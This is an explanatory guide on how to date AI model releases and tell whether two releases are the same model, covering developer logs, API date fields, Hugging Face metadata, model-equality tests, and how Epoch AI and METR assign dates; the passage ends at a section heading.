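Shutdown dates need even more care because many are only plans. Google warns that the shutdown dates in its table are the earliest possible ones. In June 2026 the table listed 16 October for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by 3 August Google had removed that date, according to Tech Dev Notes. A planned shutdown counts as a shutdown only once a later record confirms that it happened.

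### System cards and dates in model IDs

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Many developers publish it on launch day, so it is a useful second record. But OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after it announced the model, so a card's date alone doesn't establish when a model was released.

The date in a model ID tends to be earlier than the release date. Google released `imagen-4.0-generate-preview-06-06` on 24 June 2025, 18 days after the date in its name. Some IDs are also ambiguous. Google launched `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025` on 25 September 2025, and its lifecycle table shortens the ending to `09-25`, which could mean September 2025 or 25 September. Both readings are correct here, but in `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-05-20` the same format can only mean 20 May.

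### Dates from model-list APIs

Some developers let programs request a list of available models, with a date for each. Anthropic's *List Models* documentation defines the `created_at` field as the time Anthropic released the model, despite the field's name. OpenAI's similar field, `created`, gives the time OpenAI created the model, which may be earlier than the release.

Anthropic says the release date field may hold an "epoch value" if the date is unknown. In computing, an epoch is the zero point of a clock, usually 1 January 1970, and is unrelated to Epoch AI. A Claude model dated 1970 therefore has no recorded release date.

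The list also leaves out retired models unless the user asks for them, so a single request can miss much of the company's history. It has a field for the planned retirement date, but Anthropic cautions that a deprecated model can still be running after that date. The `lifecycle` field shows whether Anthropic has retired it.

The sample responses in such documentation are not evidence of when a model was released. Anthropic's sample dates Claude Opus 5.5 to 21 September 2026, but it gives this active model a deprecation date in 2019 and an input limit of zero. According to Reuters, Anthropic launched the model on 22 September. An older sample gave Claude Sonnet 4 the date 19 February 2025, though Anthropic released that model on 22 May. The date was probably left over from an example for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has 19 February in its ID. A request to the API returns the real value.

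### Time zones and press reports

Many timestamps are dates with a meaningless time attached. Google Cloud's release notes feed stamps the entry for 2 April 2026 at midnight California summer time (UTC−7), while Anthropic's sample uses midnight UTC. If a program converts Anthropic's stamp to California summer time, it becomes 5 p.m. on the previous day. When the time is exactly midnight, it is safer to keep the date and drop the time.

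Newspapers in different time zones can date the same release a day apart, as may have happened with Mint's date for Gemini 4 Neon. A one-day conflict between press reports is rarely worth much effort to resolve if the developer's log has a date.

Press reports are more useful for questions about access, such as which subscribers could use a model or whether partners had it early, because developers often leave those details out of their logs.

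### Repository dates on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download. Each model has a repository, a project folder that keeps a history of saved changes, called commits.

Hugging Face defines `created_at` as the date on which someone created the repository on its site. The company only began storing creation dates on 2 March 2022, so older repositories show a default of 23:29:04 UTC on that day instead of their true date. In a table of model repositories on Hugging Face, many models based on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, have that exact timestamp.

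The default date can make a project appear to have been created after it was publicized. Seven of the small web apps that Hugging Face featured in its *Spaces of the week* on 18 October 2021 have a creation date of 2 March 2022, 135 days later. Their creation time is 23:29:35, half a minute after the official minimum, so a filter that removes only the exact default would miss them. It is better to treat every creation date of 2 March 2022 as unknown.

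A repository's creation date can also be earlier than the model's release. A developer can create a private repository, upload files to it for weeks and make it public on launch day, which doesn't change the creation date.

The `last_modified` field gives the date of the last commit, so even correcting a typo in the description changes it. Commit dates can also be impossible, because Git, which records them, normally uses the clock on the committer's computer. The metadata accompanying *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) includes a last-modified date in October 2012, several years before Hugging Face existed.

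Puri used commit histories to date more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. The leaderboard recorded when each model was tested, but it opened only in mid-2023, so a model from 2022 could have a test date in late 2023. Puri therefore wrote a program to find the first commit that added a `config.json` file, which holds a model's basic settings, and treated that commit as a sign that a training run had happened. This method also avoids the default creation date of March 2022, since a commit history can go back further.

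Puri then checked the results by hand against public announcements for the Llama, Mistral and Phi-2 models, and found them consistent in every case. This is encouraging, but these are famous models from organisations that announce their releases. Most small developers on such a leaderboard publish no announcement to check against, and Puri claims success only for the models checked.

Puri also admits that a developer can revise a model after the date the program finds. Suppose a developer uploads a model in September 2022 that scores 50% on the benchmarks. In June 2023 the developer replaces the files with a better version that scores 75%, and the leaderboard tests it in September 2023. The method would date the 75% score to September 2022, nine months before the better version was uploaded.

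Puri expects few such errors, because substantial revisions are expensive and a laboratory would normally give the revised model a new name, as Meta did with Llama 3. That is plausible for large laboratories, but Puri did not measure how often it happens. Testers can avoid the problem by recording the commit they tested, which Hugging Face identifies in the `sha` field, and dating the score by that commit.

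### Gemini 3 Pro Preview

The page *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* in LLM Reference, an online model directory, gives the model's release date as 1 September 2025. Google's API log gives 18 November 2025, 78 days later. Both sources list the same ID, `gemini-3-pro-preview`, so the two dates can't belong to different snapshots.

Several other records support November. Google's lifecycle table and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* both give 18 November, and the latter lists the launch stage as public preview. Vercel, which resells access to models, and Epoch AI list the same date. These records aren't fully independent, since resellers and datasets probably copy Google, but Google's two platforms sometimes give different dates, and here they match.

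The earliest traces of the model don't support the September date. TestingCatalog's *Google plans to release Gemini 3 Pro Preview in November* (2025) reported that the ID `gemini-3-pro-preview-11-2025` had appeared in code for Vertex AI, and that Google had earlier been testing the model on some AI Studio users. The site expected selected users to get access in November and everyone else in December. A site that looks for unreleased models is very unlikely to have missed one that the public had been using since 1 September.

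LLM Reference gives no source for its date. The first of a month is a common filler when someone knows only the month, or is guessing. The page's description also gives the input price as $0.20 per million tokens while its price table gives $2.00, which is another sign of careless data entry. Vercel lists $2.00 for ordinary input and $0.20 for text the system has already stored, so the $0.20 in the description is probably the price for stored text.

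The shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview is a good test of plans against records. On 26 February 2026, Google announced that it would shut the model down on 9 March. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one user objected that Google's policy promised at least two weeks' notice for previews, and asked for a delay until 12 March. According to the API log, Google shut the model down on 9 March as planned, 111 days after launch.

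Other parts of the plan are harder to confirm. Someone apparently on Google's staff warned in the thread that requests for the old ID would return an error, but Google redirected them instead. Google also planned to move its "latest" alias to the new model on 6 March, but the log has no entry for that switch.

Google's notice covered only the Gemini API and AI Studio, so the model may have stayed available longer on Google Cloud. Vercel planned to drop it on 15 May, but LLM Reference lists Vercel's retirement date as 2 November. A reseller can keep listing a model's ID long after the developer has withdrawn the model, particularly if the developer redirects requests.

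Gemini 3 Pro Preview never became generally available (GA). A missing log entry is evidence of this only if the log would have included a GA release. Google's log has GA entries for related models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro Image, but none for the text model between its launch and shutdown, or in the seven months after. The lifecycle table is consistent with this, and Google Cloud's list of current stable models has nothing dated between 12 December 2025 and 7 May 2026.

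A complete record for the model would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model ID | `gemini-3-pro-preview` |
| First public access date | 18 November 2025, as a public preview |
| GA date | None |
| Shutdown | 9 March 2026, on the Gemini API and AI Studio |
| Source | Google's API log, in a copy with entries up to 13 October 2026 |
| Rejected date | 1 September 2025, from LLM Reference, which gives no source |

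### A news page with a new date

Inferse's *AI Innovation Surges as OpenAI, Google, and Others Unveil Cutting-Edge Models* is dated 7 October 2026. The visible article fits that date reasonably well, since it describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The page is useful here only as an example of republished news, and most readers never see the details that show its age.

A web page's source code, which readers can view in a browser, contains a short description for search engines and social networks. This page's description includes the phrase "as OpenAI unveils its new generative video model, Sora" and mentions an improved GPT-4 Turbo and new embedding models. OpenAI announced all of these in January and February 2024.

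The main picture's web address also suggests an earlier date. The site runs on WordPress, publishing software that normally files uploaded pictures by year and month, and this picture is in the folder for April 2024. Its file name repeats the article's headline word for word. The headline was therefore almost certainly in use by April 2024, and someone later replaced the text beneath it and reset the date.

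The page's source code gives a publication time of 00:54 California time on 7 October, but has no field for a later modification. A program that relied on those fields would treat the article as entirely new. An archived copy from 2024 would prove that the article existed then. Archived copies are the first thing to look for when a page's source code contradicts the date it displays.

The new text is also a poor guide to the release date, because it presents GPT-6 Astra as a new announcement, though OpenAI had begun rolling the model out on 3 September, according to AFP. The old description is more misleading, because search results and link previews often show it beside the new date. Someone who saw only the preview could date Sora to October 2026, more than two and a half years after OpenAI announced it.

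## How can you tell whether two releases are the same model?

Datasets of AI models are prone to listing one model twice when its developer released it under two labels. For example, someone might list both the June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the identical stable version. Datasets can also combine two different models in one entry because their developer gave them the same name. OpenAI's o3 is the best-known example.

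Listing one model twice, or two models as one, distorts a chart of progress. A duplicate adds a second point with the same score at a later date, so progress seems to have stalled between the two dates. A merged entry can combine one model's score with the other's date, so an ability can seem to arrive months before or after it became available.

Strictly speaking, two releases are the same model if they have the same weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. But the same weights can give noticeably different answers in two places, because the answers also depend on how the provider runs the model. The provider can add a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's request), give the model more or less time to reason, or quantize the weights, which means rounding them to save memory and computation.

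The best evidence is a plain statement from the developer. With open-weight models, anyone can also compare the files' checksums, which are short codes calculated from their contents. Two files with the same checksum are almost certainly identical, but different checksums don't prove that the models differ, because converting the weights to another file format also changes the checksum. Outsiders can't see the weights of a model behind an API, so they have to compare its answers.

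### OpenAI's two o3 models

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024. It had let ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, test the model on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 76% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 88% with about 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the benchmark earlier that year.

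On 16 April 2025, 117 days later, OpenAI released a model called o3 to the public. ARC Prize tested it on the same puzzles, and it scored much lower. ARC Prize now calls the December model o3-preview, though its December report still has "o3" in the title.

| Model | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | Low compute, 6 samples per puzzle | 76% |
| o3-preview | High compute, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 88% |
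| Released o3 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released o3 | High reasoning effort | No valid score |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the two models, mostly on OpenAI's word:

1. The released o3 is a different model from the one ARC Prize tested in December.
2. The preview handled only text, while the released o3 also accepts images.
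3. The released o3 can't use as much computing per question as the preview did.
4. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. It didn't train the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI, though the model probably had some indirect exposure because many of the puzzles are public.
5. OpenAI fine-tuned the released o3 (gave it further training) for chat and other products.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, OpenAI also said the released model was smaller and had a different architecture.

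We know the models were different because OpenAI confirmed it. The scores alone would not have shown this, because the same model could have scored lower with less computing per question.

The reason the scores fell so far is much less clear. Beger, Yi and colleagues write in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) that the reasons "are not known". OpenAI changed several things at once, and outsiders can't undo the changes one at a time. In its December report, ARC Prize said it had not tested a version of o3 without the ARC training, so it could not separate the effect of that training from the rest.

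Even the amount of ARC training is slightly uncertain. In December, ARC Prize wrote that OpenAI had used 75% of the public training set, or 300 of its 400 puzzles. The April wording, 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, would mean about 750 of the 1,000 puzzles that Beger and colleagues count in the whole dataset. The December wording is more specific and closer to the event, so 300 is more likely.

A small experiment in a later version of the same paper gives some idea of how much such training might matter. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits that represent colours in the text version of the puzzles with arbitrary symbols. GPT-5.2's accuracy on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles had made the model dependent on the digits. The experiment was preliminary and used a different model, but a similar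 effect of about 14 points would account for a good part of o3's drop.

"Low" also refers to different settings for the two models. For the preview, it meant six samples per puzzle, whereas for the released o3 it is an option in OpenAI's API that makes the model reason more briefly. The drop from 76% to 41% therefore doesn't measure how much worse the released model is under equal conditions.

The released o3 answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles at medium effort, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if the model had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, still well below the preview's 76%.

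The high-effort run is too incomplete to compare with the preview's score of 88%. The released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles. Its full score would be about 30% if it had failed all the missing puzzles and about 93% if it had solved them all.

The missing puzzles were probably harder, too. ARC Prize found that early answers were right more often than late ones, and that models using less computing power tended to fail on the puzzles whose answers never came back. It left the run off its leaderboard for these reasons.

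A careful dataset would list o3-preview and the released o3 separately. The o3-preview entry would give an announcement date of 20 December 2024 and no first public access date. The entry for the released o3 would give a first public access date of 16 April 2025. The four months between these dates separate the announcement of one model from the release of another, though they are often described as o3's release lag.

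### When an old name reaches a new model

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had changed the model behind the name o3. A researcher who tests models through an API may not be told when the developer redirects an old name to a different model.

On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash` and requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Suppose a researcher ran a benchmark on `gemini-3.5-flash` on 1 October and repeated it on 15 October. The second run would test Gemini 3.6 Flash without producing an error, so any improvement would look like an update to Gemini 3.5 Flash or a lucky run. If the researcher plotted the second score at Gemini 3.5 Flash's release date, 19 May, it would be 63 days too early, because Gemini 3.6 Flash came out on 21 July. The same mistake with `gemini-3.7-flash` would place the score 20 days too early.

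An alias can also point to a name that the developer later redirects. In January 2026, Google pointed `gemini-pro-latest` at `gemini-3-pro-preview`. On 9 March, it redirected that ID to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so anyone using `gemini-pro-latest` should have reached that model by then.

For research, shutting a model down is better than redirecting its requests to another model, because testers notice when a request fails. Testers can also save the details that an API returns with each answer. The Gemini API, for example, includes a `modelVersion` field, which may show that another model answered. But the provider supplies this label, so an outsider who doubts it needs evidence from the answers themselves.

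### Comparing answers with a statistical test

Two endpoints that run the same weights usually give different answers to the same prompt, because a language model picks each token partly at random. A tester therefore has to check whether answers differ more between the endpoints than within each one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a cheap way to do this.

1. Choose the prompts. Gao and colleagues took 25 random passages of 100 characters from Wikipedia, in five languages, and asked the model to continue each passage.
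2. Collect answers from both endpoints under the same settings. Ten answers per prompt make 250 answers from each endpoint. In the main experiments, they cut every answer off at 50 tokens.
3. Choose a way to measure the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Calculate a p-value, the probability of getting a distance at least this large if the two endpoints were really the same.
5. Reject the idea that they are the same if the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05.

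A crude measure worked best. It counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If each word is one token, "The bank was founded in 1972" and "The bank was established in 1972" match at five of six positions. Adding one word near the start of an answer shifts every later token, so even very similar answers can get a low count.

Let *S*(A,A) be the average share of matching positions between two answers from endpoint A, *S*(B,B) the same for endpoint B, and *S*(A,B) the average when one answer comes from each. The distance is

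*S*(A,A) + *S*(B,B) − 2 × *S*(A,B).

Suppose two answers from the same endpoint match at 12% of positions on average, for each of two endpoints, and two answers from different endpoints match at 9%. The distance is 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.06. If the endpoints ran the same model under the same conditions, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

To check whether chance could explain a distance of 0.06, the tester mixes the answers from both endpoints, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates the distance again. The tester repeats this 1,000 times and counts how many shuffles give a distance of at least 0.06. If only 12 do, the p-value is about 0.012, and the tester would conclude that the endpoints differ. Gao and colleagues also describe a version without shuffling, which compares repeated samples from the reference model with each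 other. It needs more answers from the reference model but can be better at finding differences.

This test could help identify promotions when a developer doesn't say whether it changed the model. Google released the finished version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 7 May 2026 and shut down the preview on 25 May. During those 18 days, a tester could have sent the same prompts to both model IDs. A clear difference between the responses would have been a reason to investigate before concluding that only the label had changed.

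### How well the tests work

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that helps identify AI-written text. The test also detected fine-tuning, a form of further training, more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples.

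Complete replacements were easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap except some within Meta's Llama family. It told the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 apart in 75% of trials, and the small versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in 76%. Dating releases involves the same difficulty, since a developer's successive snapshots are often closely related.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies sold access to Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the original models. They compared each endpoint with the original run at two levels of numerical precision and flagged the endpoint only if it differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

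The researchers flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. At their 1% threshold, chance alone should have produced fewer than one flag. All of Perplexity's endpoints were flagged, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. This doesn't prove that Perplexity substituted another model, because quantization or faulty settings can also change the answers.

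All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded the company. He disclosed this in the paper and said that no audited provider had seen the results before publication. The team published its code and data, so others can check the result.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later found the test less reliable. When they tried it on smaller models and their quantized versions, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. With a threshold of 0.05, a test flags about 5% of identical pairs by mistake, so a power of 5% is no better than chance. The earlier median was 77.4%. That figure covered watermarks as well as quantization, and Cai and colleagues used the shuffling version of the test, which can be weaker, but neither difference fully explains such a large gap.

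Cai and colleagues also tested two simpler methods. One was to train a program to recognise each model's writing style. Earlier researchers had distinguished unrelated models this way with about 98% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing, when the task was to distinguish a model from its quantized version.

The other method is to ask the model what it is. Models usually gave only a family name and a developer, and fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or quantization produced a reliable answer. Other companies' models often misidentified themselves when a system prompt told them they were Llama, made by Meta. The name a model gives is therefore poor evidence of whether two releases are the same model.

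Some tests use more than the text of an answer. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token, average these log probabilities, and test whether the averages have shifted since the previous check. They report that this method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

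At that price, a tester could check a model every day, which would help to date silent changes. Google's log doesn't show when `gemini-pro-latest` switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It could have been any day from 19 February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, to 9 March. A daily record of log probabilities could have narrowed this to one day, if the API reported them for that model. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API reported the top 20 log probabilities and Google Cloud's the top five, but Anthropic's reported none.

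Unofficial resellers may not serve the model they advertise, which is a further risk for anyone collecting benchmark scores. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited such resellers, called shadow APIs. It applied the test from Gao and colleagues to three resellers and eight model configurations, using two sets of difficult academic questions and two sets of harmful requests. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" both differed from OpenAI's versions on the academic questions. A separate fingerprinting method, which tries to identify a model from its answers, also suggested a mismatch, so scores collected through that reseller shouldn't be plotted as GPT-5's.

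### Missing snapshots and hidden instructions

All these tests need something to compare the current answers with. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires a reference model that the tester can run freely. The tester gets one answer per prompt from the API and checks where it ranks among many answers from the reference model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. This method suits Llama, whose weights are public, but not a retired Gemini or GPT model that nobody outside the company can run.

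If a model is no longer available, testers can use answers saved while it was. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference sample can come from the same API at an earlier date. Running their set of Wikipedia prompts cost at most $0.14 per endpoint, so a tester can easily afford to save a sample on launch day. Ordinary benchmark records are less useful because they often contain only one answer per question and may omit the exact settings.

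Comparing a model's old answers with new ones proves little unless both were produced under the same conditions. For example, ARC Prize published the o3 preview's attempts at public puzzles from its high-compute run, so a tester could compare them with the released o3's answers. But the preview used far more computing per puzzle than the public can buy. The answers might well differ even if the weights were identical, so the tester couldn't tell whether a difference came from the weights or the computing.

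A hidden system prompt causes a similar problem. If the provider adds an instruction to answer more briefly, the answers change even though the weights are the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines a change as a difference in a model's parameters between two dates, but also lists new system prompts among the modifications a deployed model can undergo. From outside, a new prompt and new parameters can look the same. Testers can keep their own instructions constant, but they can't remove text that the provider adds.

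The provider can also change the default settings. In July 2026, Google deprecated `temperature`, which controls how random a model's answers are, and two related settings. If testers can no longer set these values themselves, a change in the defaults could look like a new model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a test that finds no difference doesn't certify that the provider is serving the right model, because it covers only the prompts the researchers sampled. A dishonest provider could send some requests to the real model and the rest to a cheaper one, or recognise well-known benchmark questions and use the real model only for those. An honest developer can cause the same problem by moving users to a new snapshot in batches.

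A large distance between the outputs of two versions also does not mean a large difference in ability, because both can fail the same task in completely different ways. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found that differences in distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. For a chart of capability, it is therefore safer to test both versions on the benchmark, even if a statistical test has shown that they differ.

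### Models built on another company's model

A company can download an open-weight model, give it a new name and sell it as its own. If the weights are unchanged, this is relabelling, and the model should keep its original release date. If the company trains the model further, the result is a new snapshot with its own date. Disclosing the original model doesn't change the weights, though it does affect how far to trust the company.

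In September 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-weight model. He said it was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. But independent testers couldn't reproduce his scores with the files he had uploaded, and some who compared weights reported that Reflection's looked more like Llama 3's than Llama 3.1's.

Shumer also gave some testers access to a private API, which performed better than the uploaded files. Users claimed that it was serving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly because of how the model described itself. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, later denied this and blamed a bug in the evaluation code for some of the inflated scores. The use of Claude remains an allegation, unlike the descent from Llama, which is well established. Either way, scores from the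 private API shouldn't be attributed to the public files, since nobody has shown that the two were the same model.

Composer 2 is a clearer example of further training on a base that its developer did not at first disclose. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, released the model in March 2026. A user soon found a model ID containing "kimi", and Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor employee said about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot AI said Cursor was using its model under an authorised commercial arrangement.

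If Cursor's account is right, Composer 2 is much more than a relabelled Kimi. A test for identical answers would not have revealed the connection, because even brief fine-tuning can make two models measurably different. Measuring how far apart the two models are might have been more informative. When Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models, those from the same family were usually close together. But a small distance is only a clue, because two companies may have trained on similar data without sharing any weights.

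The model ID and Cursor's confirmation are much stronger evidence. A dataset should date Composer 2 to March 2026 and record Kimi K2.5 as its base. Someone counting capable coding models would include both, but someone counting companies that have trained such a model from scratch shouldn't include Cursor based on Composer 2 alone.

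## How do the main datasets date models?

Epoch AI accepts the date of a model's publication, announcement or release, while METR uses the announcement date. Both rules give the same date for most recent models, because companies now usually announce a model and open it to customers on the same day. The dates differ for previews, old models that nobody can test any more, and models that only selected organisations can use.

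### Epoch AI's single date field

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models and has one date field, "Publication date". Epoch defines it as the model's "publication, announcement, or release date", but doesn't specify which to use when these dates differ.

If Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th, so the date can be off by up to 16 days. If it knows only the year, it enters 1 July, so the date can be off by up to 183 days.

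| What Epoch knows | Date entered | Furthest possible true date | Largest error | Average error if every day is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year and month | 15th of the month | The 31st | 16 days | About 8 days |
| Year only | 1 July | 31 December | 183 days | About 91 days |

The error in the gap between two models can be even larger. If one model came out on 1 January and another on 31 December of the same year, and Epoch knew only the year, it would date both to 1 July, making the gap zero instead of almost a year.

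A filled-in date looks exactly like a real one. For example, Epoch dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 15 October 2025, and Anthropic released it that day, but the date alone doesn't show this. Epoch's staff record the evidence for each entry in their notes on the model, so readers can check the date there.

These rules matter mostly for obscure or old models. For well-known ones, the choice of event makes more difference. Epoch AI published an ECI table with data up to December 2025, and the next table compares some of its dates with the dates of first public access.

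| Model in Epoch's table | Epoch's date | Event on that date | First public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | First finished snapshot on Google Cloud | April 2024, as a preview |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 March 2025 | A revised version | December 2024, for the original |
| Grok 3 | 9 April 2025 | API access | February 2025, for subscribers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | 9 April 2025 | Paid preview on Google Cloud | 25 March 2025 |
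| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025) | 17 June 2025 | Promotion to stable | 5 June 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Public preview | 18 November 2025 |

Epoch therefore dates one Google model by its preview and another by its finished version. Its DeepSeek-V3 date, 24 March, matches the score, because the display name shows that Epoch scored the March 2025 version. But it would be wrong to use that date as the day DeepSeek-V3 first came out.

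Epoch dates its "Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025)" row to 6 May, but gives it the display name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)". If the display name is right, Epoch has listed the June snapshot twice, as a preview with a score of 142.5 and as the stable version with a score of 146.2. It seems more likely that the display name is wrong, but anyone using the row should check which snapshot Epoch tested.

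Epoch AI also revises its dates. In a later table, it moved the first Gemini 2.5 Pro from 9 April to 31 March 2025, which is closer to the first public access date but matches none of the four dates Google has given for that snapshot. This model took the ECI record from OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI says led for a little over three months. Counting from Epoch AI's date for o1, 17 December 2024, the lead lasted 98 days if it ended on 25 March, 104 if it ended on 31 March and 113 if it ended on 9 April.

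Epoch's newer ECI tables have separate columns for the date a model such as DeepSeek-V3 first appeared ("Publication date") and the date the tested version came out ("Version release date").

### Models that the public never used

Epoch records access to a model separately from its date. It labels a model "Unreleased" if the public cannot use it. The December 2025 table includes several such models, dated by their research papers, and they are the first entries in the record list.

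| Date | Model | ECI | Could the public use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 104.0 | No |
| 13 December 2021 | GLaM (Google) | 109.0 | No |
| 28 January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 110.0 | No |
| 15 March 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 118.6 | Yes |

If an analyst removes the unreleased models, OpenAI's InstructGPT sets the first record, with a score of 104.6 on 27 January 2022. It doesn't set a record in the full table because GLaM already had a higher score, though the scores are rough (Epoch's interval for GLaM runs from 89 to 116). An analyst can legitimately use the full list to track what laboratories had built or the shorter one to track what other people could use.

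### METR's announcement rule

In METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) plot each model against its "release date", which they define as the day the laboratory "first publicly announced" the model. This is the announcement date in the terms used here, although METR's dates are often described as dates of public release.

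GPT-3 is a good test of which rule METR follows because its possible release dates are far apart. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020, let selected developers use it from June, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. METR's chart dates GPT-3 to May 2020, as its written definition requires. A chart based on first public access would place it about a year and a half later.

The chart's April 2025 date for o3 fits either rule, because METR tested the released version, not o3-preview, and OpenAI announced the released version on the day it came out.

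The list of updates on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the current chart, also gives the date METR added each model. These dates should not go into a chart as release dates. METR explains that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that publication can come much later. It added Gemini 3 Pro on 3 February 2026, 77 days after Google opened the preview. The list also has GPT-5 on 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released it. METR put the page online only in February 2026, so it presumably filled in the older entries afterwards.

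METR will add a model before it reaches general availability. It added Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro while Google offered both only as previews, and its update list omits "preview" from their names.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 models from METR's public data on 228 tasks. They used release dates only to place the models on the chart, so a wrong date moves a model's point left or right without changing its time horizon, but it can change the slope of a line fitted through the points.

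Epoch AI takes the time horizons on its page *METR Time Horizons* directly from METR's analysis, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

### Stand-in models

OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from its API before METR could test them. METR instead tested later models as stand-ins and plotted them at the original models' dates. Kwa and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose the closest models still available, which OpenAI advertised as performing equally well.

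| Plotted as | Plotted at | Model tested | Stand-in released | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | `davinci-002` | August 2023 | About 39 months |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` | September 2023 | About 18 months |

If OpenAI's claim is right, the older dates are correct. Plotting `davinci-002` at August 2023 would put GPT-3's level of ability five months after GPT-4, which would make no sense on a chart of the best models at each time.

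But the claim comes from OpenAI, which wanted customers to switch, and METR could no longer run the originals to check it. If a stand-in is better than the model it replaces, its point is too high for its date. The fitted line then starts too high and rises too slowly, which makes the doubling time too long. A worse stand-in would make the doubling time too short. The stand-in seems more likely to be better, since OpenAI had years of extra experience by 2023 and customers would have complained about a worse replacement. However, OpenAI also had reasons to make the replacement cheaper to run, which can make a model less capable. Comparing the stand-in's results on old benchmarks with the scores OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020 would help show whether it is better or worse.

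METR's score for GPT-2 also depends partly on using `davinci-002` as a stand-in. GPT-2 can't take in enough text at once to work with METR's usual software, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on all the longer tasks, arguing that `davinci-002`, a far more capable model, had scored zero on them. This argument holds even if `davinci-002` is better than the original GPT-3, because a stronger model's failure on all these tasks is good evidence that GPT-2 would have failed them. They also found that removing the assumed zeros made almost no difference to their results.

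Later researchers have followed METR. A June 2026 paper on time horizons without written reasoning plots GPT-3 at May 2020 and GPT-3.5 at March 2022, but tests `davinci-002` and `gpt-3.5-turbo`. Using `gpt-3.5-turbo` is harder to defend than METR's choice. METR's footnote covers `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`, which OpenAI offered as a replacement for its older text-completion models, whereas `gpt-3.5-turbo` is the chat model, first released to developers in March 2023. The name is also an alias that by 2026 pointed to a snapshot dated January 2024, so a score recorded under it could be plotted about 22 months before the tested version existed.

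### ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis

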